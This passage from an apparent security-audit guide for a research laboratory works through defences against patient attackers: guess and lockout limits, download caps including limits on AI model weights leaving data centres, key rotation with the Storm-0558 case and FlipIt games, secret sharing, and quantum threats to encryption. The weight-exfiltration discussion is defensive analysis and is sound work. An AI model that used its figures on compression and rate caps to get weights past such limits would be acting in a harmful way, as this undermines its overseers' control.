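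This advice depends on an assumption about how long the attacker will keep guessing. If the limit is 100 guesses in total, a list of the 100 most likely passwords would cover what the attacker can try. But if the owner's logins keep resetting the count, one guess a day adds up to 3,650 in ten years, and ten a day to 36,500. The laboratory's list should be at least as long as the ten-year total, even though an attacker in a hurry would never get that far down it.

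### Phishing-resistant login

A limit on guesses does not help if a member of staff types the code into a fake login page, because the attacker then needs only one attempt. This deception is called phishing, and it too is more likely to succeed the longer an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attacker sends each of the 5,000 staff one convincing message a year, and each message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a working login. Over ten years, the attacker sends 50,000 messages and has a 99 percent chance of at least one success. A member of staff who gets one odd message a year has little reason to suspect a campaign.

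NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that doesn't depend on the user's vigilance. The usual tool is a hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret cryptographic key. The website sends the device a random number, and the device signs it in a way that ties the signature to the genuine site or to that particular connection, so a fake site can't log in by passing the signature on. One-time codes don't have this protection, because a person can copy a code into any page.

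Login prompts on a phone have a similar weakness. Some systems used to let the owner approve a login just by pressing a button, and attackers sent one request after another until a tired owner pressed it. NIST no longer accepts this method, or a variant in which the owner compares two codes. For the prompts it still accepts, it recommends limiting either their rate or their total number since the last successful login. Only a limit on the total would constrain an attacker who sends one prompt a month, and the owner's next login would reset the count.

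Hardware keys cost money, and people lose them. The laboratory would need more than 5,000 of them, with spares, and another way to log in for anyone who leaves a key at home. If the alternative is a six-digit code, an attacker can guess the code instead. The auditor should work out the ten-year total for the weakest method that the login page accepts, including account recovery, even if staff hardly ever use it.

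### Lockout as a weapon

A hard limit on failures also lets an attacker lock owners out of their accounts. At the rate that OWASP allows, disabling all 5,000 accounts would take about an hour. If each re-registration in person takes ten minutes, the help desk would need 833 hours, or about two weeks for ten people. A patient attacker could wait to do this until the laboratory urgently needs its systems.

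NIST suggests several measures that make this harder. The login page can set a test that automated programs tend to fail. It can also make users wait after each failed attempt, with the wait growing as the count approaches the limit, for example from 30 seconds to an hour. Using up the last guesses then takes days, which gives staff time to react. The system can also consider whether the attempt comes from the owner's usual location, IP address and browser.

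The laboratory could give each account two budgets of password attempts, one for devices the owner has used before and one for all others. A remote attacker could then use up the second without affecting logins from the owner's laptop. Both budgets have to be finite, because an intruder may control that laptop. The laboratory could also ask for the hardware key before the password. A stranger without the key would then never reach the password prompt, and so could neither guess the password nor use up the owner's attempts.

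Where none of this is practical, the choice depends on what the account can access. For an ordinary mailbox, a temporary lockout may be the better compromise, because an hour's delay does less harm than losing 5,000 mailboxes. For accounts that can open the ten-year file, the laboratory should accept the inconvenience of a hard limit, because there are fewer of them and their owners can re-register in person.

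### Data leaving the network

A download cap works like a limit on guesses, except that the attacker's progress doesn't depend on luck. A cap of 100 megabytes a day would increase the time needed to copy the laboratory's whole file from 2.7 years to 27, well past the ten-year horizon.

But compression reduces this margin. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how it helps a thief, who can take a smaller copy instead of the original. If the laboratory's file compresses to a quarter of its size, a thief taking 100 megabytes a day can remove it in 6.8 years. To prevent that for the full ten years, the cap would have to be below about 68 megabytes a day. Data that is already compressed or encrypted hardly shrinks, so the laboratory should test its own file before setting the cap.

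*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues for a lifetime budget on data leaving data centres that hold AI models. If only 10 gigabytes ever leave, an attacker can't steal more than that by any method. The guarantee holds only if the budget counts every way out, including backups, e-mail and portable drives. It also limits only the quantity, so a thief who can choose which 10 gigabytes to take, or 1 percent of the laboratory's file, will take the most valuable part.

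A strict limit also restricts legitimate users, because their traffic counts toward the same total. Ten gigabytes over ten years is less than 3 megabytes a day for the whole laboratory. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes shrinking legitimate traffic. A data centre can compress its outgoing text and then set a lower limit, because text compresses very well and a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) generally do not. In the strictest version, the most capable model sends only very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside, which writes the full text. The laboratory could similarly have researchers run their analyses inside the isolated network and take out only the results.

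*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits that the AI company Anthropic has placed on how fast data can leave the systems holding its models' weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief must either cause unusual traffic, which security staff can block, or take a long time. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be so low that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network. It reports that setting the limits also improved detection, because staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

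These limits are a delay control. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes them as making the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The report doesn't give the rate. If a hypothetical 10 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, an attacker could steal 2 terabytes of weights in 200 days. If the theft were never detected, the cap would have to be below about 550 megabytes a day to keep the attacker from finishing within ten years, and lower still if the weights can be compressed. The weights may not need protection for as long as the laboratory's file, since newer models overtake old ones, although a model that can help someone make a weapon stays dangerous after better ones exist.

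Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop a patient state attacker. The 2025 report puts APT-level attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of this level of protection, and the 2026 report says that defending against them would take more security investment than the company has yet made. The 2025 report also says that weights may eventually have to move to networks with no outside connection, and describes the limits as a step in that direction.

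A company that sells access to a model can't cut the connection completely, because customers need the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends rate limits, quotas, and a rule that every message leaving the server must match an incoming request. This rule would stop an intruder's program from sending data out unprompted, however slowly. The program could still hide data in replies to an accomplice posing as a customer, so the company also has to check who its customers are and limit the total data each one receives.

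## Key rotation and expiring credentials

Limits on guessing don't stop an attacker who has stolen a key. Key rotation limits how long the stolen key stays useful. The defender replaces the key on a schedule, and systems then reject anything made with the old one. A credential with an expiry date stops working automatically.

The laboratory's signing key is really a pair. The key server keeps a private half, which signs tokens, and other machines hold a public half, which can check a signature but can't produce one. Rotation takes three steps:

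1. The key server creates a new pair and sends the new public half to every machine that checks tokens.
2. When all the machines have it, the server starts signing with the new private half.
3. When the last token signed with the old key has expired, every machine deletes the old public half.

A stolen key works until the laboratory removes the matching public key from its machines, even if the laboratory has issued new keys on schedule.

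Rotation also doesn't recover anything the thief has already taken, or remove any spare account or hidden program the thief has set up.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the best-documented failure of rotation. The Board was a US panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese state, read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

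The group forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had made in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's business e-mail also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so the group could open almost any mailbox on the service.

Microsoft had automated rotation for its business login system but changed the consumer keys infrequently and by hand. In 2021, a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. It left the 2016 key active and had no alarm for the age of active keys.

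The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. The department had paid for a more detailed log that recorded access to individual e-mails, and its analysts had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that used this log to compare the applications opening mailboxes with those that normally did. On 16 June 2023 the alert went off several times. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices and took ten days to realise that somebody was forging tokens.

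Cancelling the key shut the group out, and it almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. It also kept trying to make tokens with the cancelled key, which helped Microsoft trace the intrusion because any token signed with that key now had to be a forgery. Nobody should be using a retired key, so a defender can treat even the first attempt to use one as a sign of theft. Had Microsoft retired the key on time, the forged tokens would have failed in 2023, and an alarm on retired keys could have exposed the theft.

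Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it said the most probable was that the key had leaked in a file saved after a system crash, but it never found such a file. It also believes, without direct evidence, that the theft is connected to the same group's intrusion between April and August 2021. If so, the key should already have been retired when the group broke in. Had it been retired, the group might have stolen its successor instead, and if Microsoft had also kept that key for about five years, it would still have worked in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends rotating keys automatically at short intervals, such as monthly, and monitoring the rotation. With monthly rotation, any key stolen in the summer of 2021 would have expired more than a year and a half before the group used it.

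### FlipIt

How often to rotate keys depends on how often a thief can steal them. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this contest between defender and thief as a game. Three of the four researchers worked at the security company RSA, which had lost secret login keys to attackers in 2011. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that industry researchers also link Storm-0558 to that theft.

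In the game, a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a key. Either can move at any moment, the defender by rotating the key and the attacker by stealing it, and whoever moved last is in control. Moves are hidden, so players learn who was in control only by making a move themselves. Each move also has a cost. A player's benefit is

γ − kα,

where γ is the share of time in control, α is the number of moves per day and k is the cost of one move, measured in days of control. If a theft costs the thief as much as 60 days with the key are worth, the thief's k is 60.

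Suppose the laboratory rotates its signing key every 90 days, and a thief steals the key once a year at a time unrelated to the schedule. On average the theft comes halfway through a rotation period, so the thief has a working key for 45 days a year, or about 12 percent of the time. Monthly rotation would reduce this to about 4 percent.

Twelve percent of ten years is about 450 days. If the key gave access to the secret file, and the laboratory capped downloads at 1 gigabyte a day, the thief could copy 450 gigabytes, almost half the file. The share of time in control is also a poor measure when a thief needs the key only once, for example to plant a hidden program, which might take less than an hour. Van Dijk and colleagues intend the game for attackers who want lasting control, not for a one-time mission.

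When the attacker and defender both move at fixed intervals and neither knows the other's timing, the player with the higher cost per move ends up with a benefit of zero. With equal costs, each controls the key half the time, and the cost of its moves cancels out what it gains. The defender can therefore gain a lot by lowering the cost of each rotation. This is the main argument for automating rotation, since staff will postpone a manual rotation that risks an outage.

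A defender can also make theft unprofitable by rotating often enough. With 90-day rotation, a thief who doesn't know the schedule gets at most 45 days of access per theft on average, so a thief who needs 60 days to break even (k = 60) should give up. But if that thief can steal just after each change, each theft yields nearly 90 days, and the thief should continue. To deter this thief as well, the laboratory would have to rotate more often than every 60 days.

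### Fixed and random intervals

A thief who has learned a fixed schedule can steal each new key on the day it appears, and so have a working key almost all the time. The obvious remedy is to make the schedule unpredictable. In the simplest version, the laboratory has a 1 in 90 chance of changing the key each day, so changes are 90 days apart on average. The thief then can't use the time since the last change to predict the next one.

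Under this scheme, the chance that a stolen key still works after t days is about e^(−t/90). If the thief steals every δ days, averaging this chance over the δ days gives the thief's share of the time:

(1 − e^(−δ/90)) ÷ (δ/90).

If the thief steals every 90 days, the share is 63 percent. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that against random changes like these, the thief's best strategy is either to steal at regular intervals or to give up, even if each theft reveals exactly when the last change took place.

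| The thief's behaviour | Share of time with the key, changes every 90 days | Share of time with the key, random changes 90 days apart on average |
|---|---|---|
| One theft a year, without knowing the schedule | 12% | 24% |
| One theft every 90 days, without knowing the schedule | 50% | 63% |
| A theft immediately after every change | Almost 100% | Almost 100%, but only if the thief can see each change |

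Rotating keys at random intervals helps against a thief who knows the schedule but hurts against one who doesn't, because a theft at an arbitrary moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The thief has an average of 45 days left with fixed gaps and 90 with random gaps. van Dijk and colleagues prove that, at a given rate of moves, fixed intervals with a random starting date are best if the opponent learns nothing during the game.

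They also tested a compromise in which the defender waits for a fixed time after each change and then adds a random delay. In their simulations against a thief who learns the time of the last change with each theft, this raised the defender's benefit by 15 to 140 percent over purely random changes. If the laboratory waited 45 days and then added a random delay averaging another 45, a thief who struck once a year would keep the key for about 56 days.

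The last row of the table shows the weakness of random timing. The thief can see when a signing key changes, because the new public half goes to every machine that checks tokens, and the old key stops working. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, in *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, therefore assume that the attacker notices every reset immediately. They also assume that a theft takes a random amount of time, and that a reset defeats any attack still in progress. Under these conditions, the defender does best by resetting at a fixed interval. Laszka and colleagues say this contradicts FlipIt's lesson that defenders should be unpredictable against an attacker who adapts.

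The two results follow from different assumptions, and an example shows why fixed intervals work better in the second case. Suppose a theft takes 90 days on average and the thief starts again after every key change. With fixed 90-day rotation, the thief holds the key 37 percent of the time. With random changes that average 90 days apart, the figure is 50 percent, because the long gaps give the thief time to finish the theft and use the key. Unpredictable timing doesn't help here, since the thief always starts at once. Fixed 30-day rotation reduces the thief's share to 15 percent.

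In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) extend this model to several keys and to players who can make only a limited number of moves. They too point out that a thief can easily detect an expired key. They find that rotating keys at fixed intervals is the defender's best response when the attacker's timing follows the same random pattern after every reset.

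For its signing key, the laboratory should therefore prefer short, fixed intervals. But Laszka's assumption that a reset defeats an unfinished attack is strong. The thief may spend most of the 90 days finding a route to the key server, and changing the key doesn't close that route. In that case, the thief would need 90 days for the first key and perhaps an hour for each later one. The favourable figures apply only if the laboratory also removes footholds whenever it changes the key.

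### Patience and insiders

FlipIt already assumes that players are completely patient, since a day of control in year ten counts as much as a day now. *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, by Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues, adds a discount factor, which corresponds to w in Axelrod and Iliev's model. This lets them examine how much stealing a key must cost to deter an attacker if the defender never changes it.

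The stolen key would work forever, but the thief values each year of possession at only w times the year before. The key's total value to the thief is therefore −1 ÷ ln(w) years of possession at today's value. For w = 0.9 this is about 9.5 years, so the theft isn't worth attempting if it costs more than 9.5 years of possession are worth today. For w = 0.99 the total is about 99 years. As w approaches 1 it grows without limit, so no finite cost deters a completely patient thief from stealing a key that never expires.

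Rotation removes this advantage. If the key changes every 90 days, a theft gives at most 90 days of control, however patient the thief is. To hold the key continuously for ten years, the thief would have to steal it about 40 times. If each theft independently has a 5 percent chance of discovery, the laboratory has an 87 percent chance of discovering at least one, compared with 5 percent for a single theft of a permanent key.

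Defenders discount the future too, and Merlevede and colleagues find that those who discount it more always rotate less often, partly because the burden of a rotation comes before the protection. Microsoft's 2021 decision to pause key rotation fits this pattern, since the outage was immediate and the damage from the old key came two years later.

*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider to the game, who may be malicious, careless or bribed by the attacker. The insider leaks a share of whatever the defender still controls, without taking over the key. In the paper's equilibria, the defender benefits only by moving more often than the attacker. If a theft costs the attacker four times what a rotation costs the defender, the defender's benefit without an insider is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. It falls to 0.55 if a careless or bribed insider leaks 20 percent. Faster rotation doesn't recover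 the lost 0.2, because this insider has legitimate access to each new key or to what it protects.

Jiao and colleagues also find that a defender facing a malicious insider sometimes gains from higher costs, because they leave less for the insider to steal. This result follows from how the insider's payoff is defined in the model, and an auditor shouldn't rely on it.

### When the intruder is on the key server

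These calculations apply only when each theft takes a separate effort. An intruder with administrator rights on the key server can copy every new key with almost no effort, much as Volt Typhoon kept returning for current passwords, so even hourly rotation would make no difference.

One defence is to keep the private key where the server can't read it. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates a key internally and signs whatever the server submits, without releasing the key. An intruder on the server can still use the module to sign forged tokens, but can't extract the key. After the laboratory removes the intruder, it only has to cancel the tokens already signed. Some of these may not expire for years, so the laboratory should replace the key anyway and have its machines reject any token with an unusually long life.

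A safe sequence is to build a new key server from a clean copy, issue its administrators new credentials from machines the intruder has never controlled, create the new key on that server, and only then delete the old public key everywhere.

The 90-day certificates that identify the laboratory's machines have a similar weakness. Many systems let a machine renew its certificate by presenting the current one. A thief who has copied the certificate and its private key can then renew it every 90 days for ten years. Renewal has to depend on something the thief lacks, such as a key locked in the machine's hardware or an administrator's approval.

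The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends another check that doesn't depend on keeping the key secret. The login server records every token it issues in a database, and other systems accept a token only if it appears there. Google rebuilt much of its login system this way after attackers broke into it in 2009. A thief with a copied key could still forge a token with a valid signature, but other systems would reject it unless the thief could also write to the database. Every check needs a working connection to the database, and the Board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

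### Forward secrecy

A stolen signing key is dangerous from the theft onwards, but a stolen decryption key can also open earlier messages. Suppose one long-term private key can decrypt all of the laboratory's traffic, and an attacker records that traffic for nine years. If the attacker steals the key in year ten, it can read all nine years of traffic, and replacing the key the next morning protects only new messages.

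Forward secrecy is the property that stealing today's long-term key doesn't expose earlier conversations. The usual method is a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret over a line that others can hear:

1. Both use two public numbers, for example 5 and 23.
2. One computer picks a temporary secret, say 4. It calculates 5⁴, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is also 4.
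3. The other picks 3 as its secret and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10.
4. The first raises the 10 it received to its own secret power, and the second does the same with the 4. The remainders of 10⁴ and 4³ are both 18, which is now their shared key.
5. When the conversation ends, both delete their temporary secrets and the shared key.

An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 4 and 10. With numbers this small, anyone can find the secrets by trial and error, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method works on an ordinary computer. The long-term key only signs the messages in steps 2 and 3 to prove who sent them, so someone who steals it later can impersonate its owner but can't decrypt old recordings.

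Forward secrecy therefore depends on the server deleting its temporary secrets. If they remain in a log or a backup, the thief can use them to reconstruct the old keys. Forward secrecy also protects messages only in transit. If the laboratory stores the decrypted messages on a file server, an intruder can read them there.

A simpler form works on a single machine. Each night, the machine puts its current key through a one-way function, keeps the result as the next day's key and deletes the old one. Someone who steals today's key can easily compute tomorrow's with the same function, but can't reverse it to recover yesterday's. Van Dijk and colleagues note that forward-secure methods protect past keys but leave future ones exposed.

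### Post-compromise security

Post-compromise security is the property that two parties can become safe again after a thief has copied all their keys. Modern messaging apps such as Signal get it by adding fresh randomness throughout a conversation:

1. When the conversation changes direction, the person replying creates a new temporary secret and sends the matching public number with the message.
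2. The other device combines this number with its own secret, as in Diffie–Hellman, and mixes the result into the current key.
3. Both devices delete the old secrets and keys.

Suppose a thief copies everything on a researcher's phone on Monday and then loses access to it. On Tuesday the phone creates a new secret that the thief has never seen. From then on, the thief can't calculate the new keys, even with a recording of every message.

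This works only if the thief has lost access to the phone and can only listen. A hidden program on the phone can read each new secret as the phone creates it. A thief who can alter messages in transit can use the copied keys to replace the new public numbers with others, and so stay between the two parties. To keep reading messages, a patient attacker must therefore keep access to the phone or interfere with the traffic continuously. Either leaves something for the defender to find, whereas a thief with a permanent key needs only to listen.

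### Proactive secret sharing

Some keys are hard to rotate. If an attacker has copied the laboratory's encrypted ten-year file, the original key will still decrypt that copy even after the laboratory re-encrypts its own with a new key. The original key therefore has to stay secret for the full ten years. Secret sharing divides such a key among several servers, so that an attacker must break into more than one to recover it.

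Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three servers should be able to recover it. The laboratory picks a random straight line that has the value 7 at position 0, such as 7 + 2x, and gives each server one point on it. The values at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 11 and 13. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

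Ordinary secret sharing has a time assumption, because the shares never change. A patient attacker can steal one this year and another in year eight. Proactive secret sharing replaces the shares at regular intervals without changing the key:

1. The servers jointly create a random line that has the value 0 at position 0, such as 3x. Each contributes part of it, so no single server chooses the line.
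2. Each server adds its value on the new line to its share. The shares 9, 11 and 13 become 12, 17 and 22.
3. The servers delete their old shares.

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 5x, so the key is still 7. But an attacker who combines the first server's old share, 9, with the second server's new one, 17, gets the line 1 + 8x and the wrong key, 1. The attacker therefore has to steal enough shares to recover the key within one interval.

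Suppose five servers hold shares of a key, any three shares can recover it, and each server independently has a 10 percent chance per year of a break-in. If the shares never change, an attacker has a 77 percent chance of collecting three within ten years. Replacing the shares every year lowers that chance to about 8 percent, and replacing them every month lowers it to about 0.08 percent.

These figures assume that the laboratory also rebuilds each server when it replaces the shares, because an intruder who remains on a server receives its new share. They also assume that the break-ins are independent, but break-ins on five identical servers with the same administrator are not. If staff assemble the whole key on one machine whenever they need it, an intruder can wait for it there. For signing and some kinds of decryption, each server can do part of the calculation, so the complete key never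 exists in one place.

### Shorter lives for web certificates

The public web is moving towards certificates that expire sooner. A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, adopted the following schedule for shortening certificate lifetimes in April 2025.

| Date of issue | Longest permitted lifetime | How long an issuer may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the site's name |
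|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

If a thief steals a website's private key at a random moment and can't steal it again, the certificate has on average half its life left. That time falls from 199 days under the old 398-day limit to about 24 days under the 47-day limit for 2029. Few organisations can replace hundreds of certificates by hand every 47 days, so the shorter limit also pushes them to automate.

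The benefit disappears if the website keeps its private key when it renews. The new certificate is public, so a thief who has copied the key can use it with that certificate too. The auditor should therefore check whether each renewal creates a new key, as well as how long the certificate lasts. Automation also gives an intruder a new target, because anyone who controls the web server, or the records that direct visitors to it, can usually pass the issuer's automatic check and obtain a valid certificate of their own.

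The schedule applies only to certificates that browsers trust by default. The laboratory sets its own limits for the certificates on its isolated network, and could choose 47 days there too.

### Why passwords are different

Under NIST's current guidelines, an organisation must not require staff to change their passwords periodically, even though the logic of key rotation would suggest it. It must force a change when there is evidence that someone else has the password.

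NIST advises against scheduled password changes because people who expect to replace a password soon tend to choose a weaker one, and the replacement is often the old password with a small change, such as a higher number at the end. An attacker who has the old password can try the same changes. Machines generate each new key at random, so an old key doesn't help an attacker guess the next one.

Suppose an attacker has stolen the passwords of all 5,000 staff, and one person in five only increases a number in the old password at each change. The attacker keeps access to about 1,000 accounts, however often the laboratory forces a change. The forced changes also give all 5,000 people a reason to pick passwords that are easy to alter.

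However, the exception in NIST's rule depends on evidence of theft, and a patient attacker who uses a stolen password rarely and from a plausible location may leave none for years. The password could then work for the whole ten years. Forced changes would at least lock the attacker out of the other 4,000 accounts, if the attacker had no other way in.

The laboratory can avoid the choice by not relying on passwords people invent. A password manager can generate a random replacement each time, which makes routine changes effective again. With hardware security keys, a stolen password isn't enough to log in. For the few accounts that can reach the ten-year file, the laboratory could also cancel all device registrations once a year and have the owners register again in person. This would remove any device an intruder had added.

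## Encrypted data recorded now and decrypted later

Replacing a key or an encryption method protects only messages that the laboratory hasn't sent yet. If an attacker has already copied an encrypted message, the copy keeps its old encryption. The attacker can store it until somebody finds a way to break that encryption. Security specialists call this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later".

Suppose the laboratory's isolated network covers two sites, and an encrypted link over a telecoms company's cable carries the ten-year file between them. An attacker with access to the cable records everything, including the opening exchange in which the two ends agree on a key. In the small Diffie–Hellman example above, the recording would contain 5, 23, 4 and 10. Both ends then delete their temporary secrets, as forward secrecy requires, so nobody can steal them later. But if the attacker ever learns to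 solve the underlying mathematical problem, they can calculate those secrets from the recorded numbers and read the file.

Encryption of this kind is therefore a delay control. The laboratory can't reset the attacker's progress because it has no access to the attacker's copy of the data. It probably won't detect the copying either, since that happens on a cable the laboratory doesn't own.

Digital signatures don't have this problem. In an October announcement, the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for code-breaking and for protecting classified networks, calls the danger to signatures "trust now, exploit later". If an attacker breaks the laboratory's signing key in 2036, but every machine deleted the public half in 2031, the forged tokens fail. The laboratory can therefore replace its signatures at any time before the break, except in equipment with a built-in key for checking its own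 updates. In a press release of 2 December, the NSA (2026) warns that such keys may be hard to change during a device's life, so the buyer has to get them right at purchase.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to change systems, and z the years until someone can break the present encryption. There is a problem if

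x + y > z.

For the laboratory, x is 10. Suppose it starts a four-year migration at the end of 2026, so y is 4. Results sent over the old link at the end of 2030 must stay secret until the end of 2040, so the old encryption has to hold for 14 years after the migration starts.

If it breaks at the end of 2035 instead, z is 9 and the laboratory is five years short. Everything sent between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030 would still need to be secret when an attacker with a full recording became able to read it. A two-year migration would reduce the shortfall to three years, but it wouldn't protect data sent before the migration finished.

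This calculation assumes that researchers keep adding results that need ten years of secrecy. If they add nothing, the current file needs protection only until the end of 2036, no matter when the laboratory sends it.

### Estimates for a quantum computer

The hardest term to estimate is z, the time until a quantum computer can break today's encryption. Most of today's key exchanges and signatures use either RSA, which is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors, or elliptic curves, often in a version of Diffie–Hellman with much shorter keys. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently solve the mathematical problems behind both. The size of such a machine is measured in qubits, its basic units of memory. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a machine has to combine many of them into each reliable, or logical, qubit.

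In 2021, the standard estimate for breaking a 2048-bit RSA key was 20 million physical qubits. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduced it to under a million. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 256-bit elliptic-curve keys and discusses a design called Pinnacle that would need far fewer qubits for RSA. Pappalardo's *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives the lowest figures for RSA. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to make one of the two main kinds of error very rare.

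| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard estimate, 2021 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, one error per 1,000 operations |
| *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies*, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | The same |
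| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Each qubit connected to ten others |
| Pappalardo, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with no errors of one kind |
| Pappalardo, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | At most 30,000 | 1 hour | The same |

The first two rows assume similar hardware, so the twentyfold fall between them came from better methods. The lowest figures depend on hardware that may be harder to build than a larger but simpler machine. For elliptic curves, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites an estimate of 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits and 24.9 to 28.2 million of the most resource-intensive operations, about half as many operations as a 2023 estimate.

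All of these figures are less certain than they look. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculated the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 using the error rates of real superconducting machines. The median was about 4.6 times the conventional figure, and the 90 percent interval spanned a factor of about forty. If the same ratio applied to an estimate of one million qubits, the machine would need 4.6 million. None of the estimates gives a date, because the date depends on how fast engineers can build the hardware. An auditor should try several values of z and see which data each one exposes.

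### Advances in mathematics

Encryption can also fail because someone finds a better way to break it with ordinary computers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit test number. The smaller RSA-260 had been factored 16 days earlier. RSA-2048 is still far out of reach for ordinary computers, and Scientific American says the same of the longer keys in use.

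In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two weaknesses in older 1024-bit RSA keys. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, one makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor, while keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Only the factoring result helps an attacker decrypt recordings. Many servers once used a single RSA key, without forward secrecy, to receive the session key for every conversation. An attacker who factors that RSA key can read every recorded conversation that relied on it, even if the owner moved to longer keys years ago.

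The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, but they can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. In November Anthropic released a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, the main new US standard for agreeing on keys. ML-KEM relies on grid-like structures called lattices.

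CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that the attack doesn't threaten ML-KEM in practice. Breaking even the smallest version this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks needed, and those were already impractical. But the group expects improvements soon and doesn't know whether they will make ML-KEM easier to break. It recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the present systems with far fewer resources.

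Some advances are not public. In its December press release, the NSA says that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement by US agencies that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) links to press reports that trace the warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. An estimate of z based on published methods can therefore be too high, and a new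 method can only reduce it.

### Official migration dates

Executive Order 14412, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), sets dates for the most important systems of US civilian agencies and directs officials to propose a rule for contractors. The NSA's October announcement covers national security systems, meaning classified and military ones. Sabin reports Google's date. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its timetable in March 2025, and NIST proposed dates for withdrawing the old methods in a November 2024 draft.

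| Who | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | From 2027 | New commercial products can support post-quantum methods |
| US national security systems | 2030 | Owners phase out older systems that can't |
| Google | 2029 | Migration complete |
| Important US civilian systems | End of 2030 | Post-quantum key exchange |
| Important US civilian systems | End of 2031 | Post-quantum signatures |
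| US federal contractors (planned rule) | End of 2030 | Compliance with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones |
| NIST (2024 draft) | 2030 and 2035 | NIST discourages 2048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallows it after 2035 |
| UK organisations | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Find affected systems, move the most important ones, finish |

Matishak and Martin also give 2035 as the date by which US agencies must finish the whole migration, but the order's text contains no such date. In December, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were among the companies that joined the call for a fast migration, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026).

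The order sets the deadline for key exchange a year before the one for signatures, which makes sense because recordings accumulate until key exchange is replaced. But a deadline is no guide to how long a particular secret matters. If the laboratory switched at the US deadline, the old encryption would still have to protect its last ten-year data until the end of 2040. If it took all the time the UK timetable allows, that date would be 2045.

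### The evidence for recording

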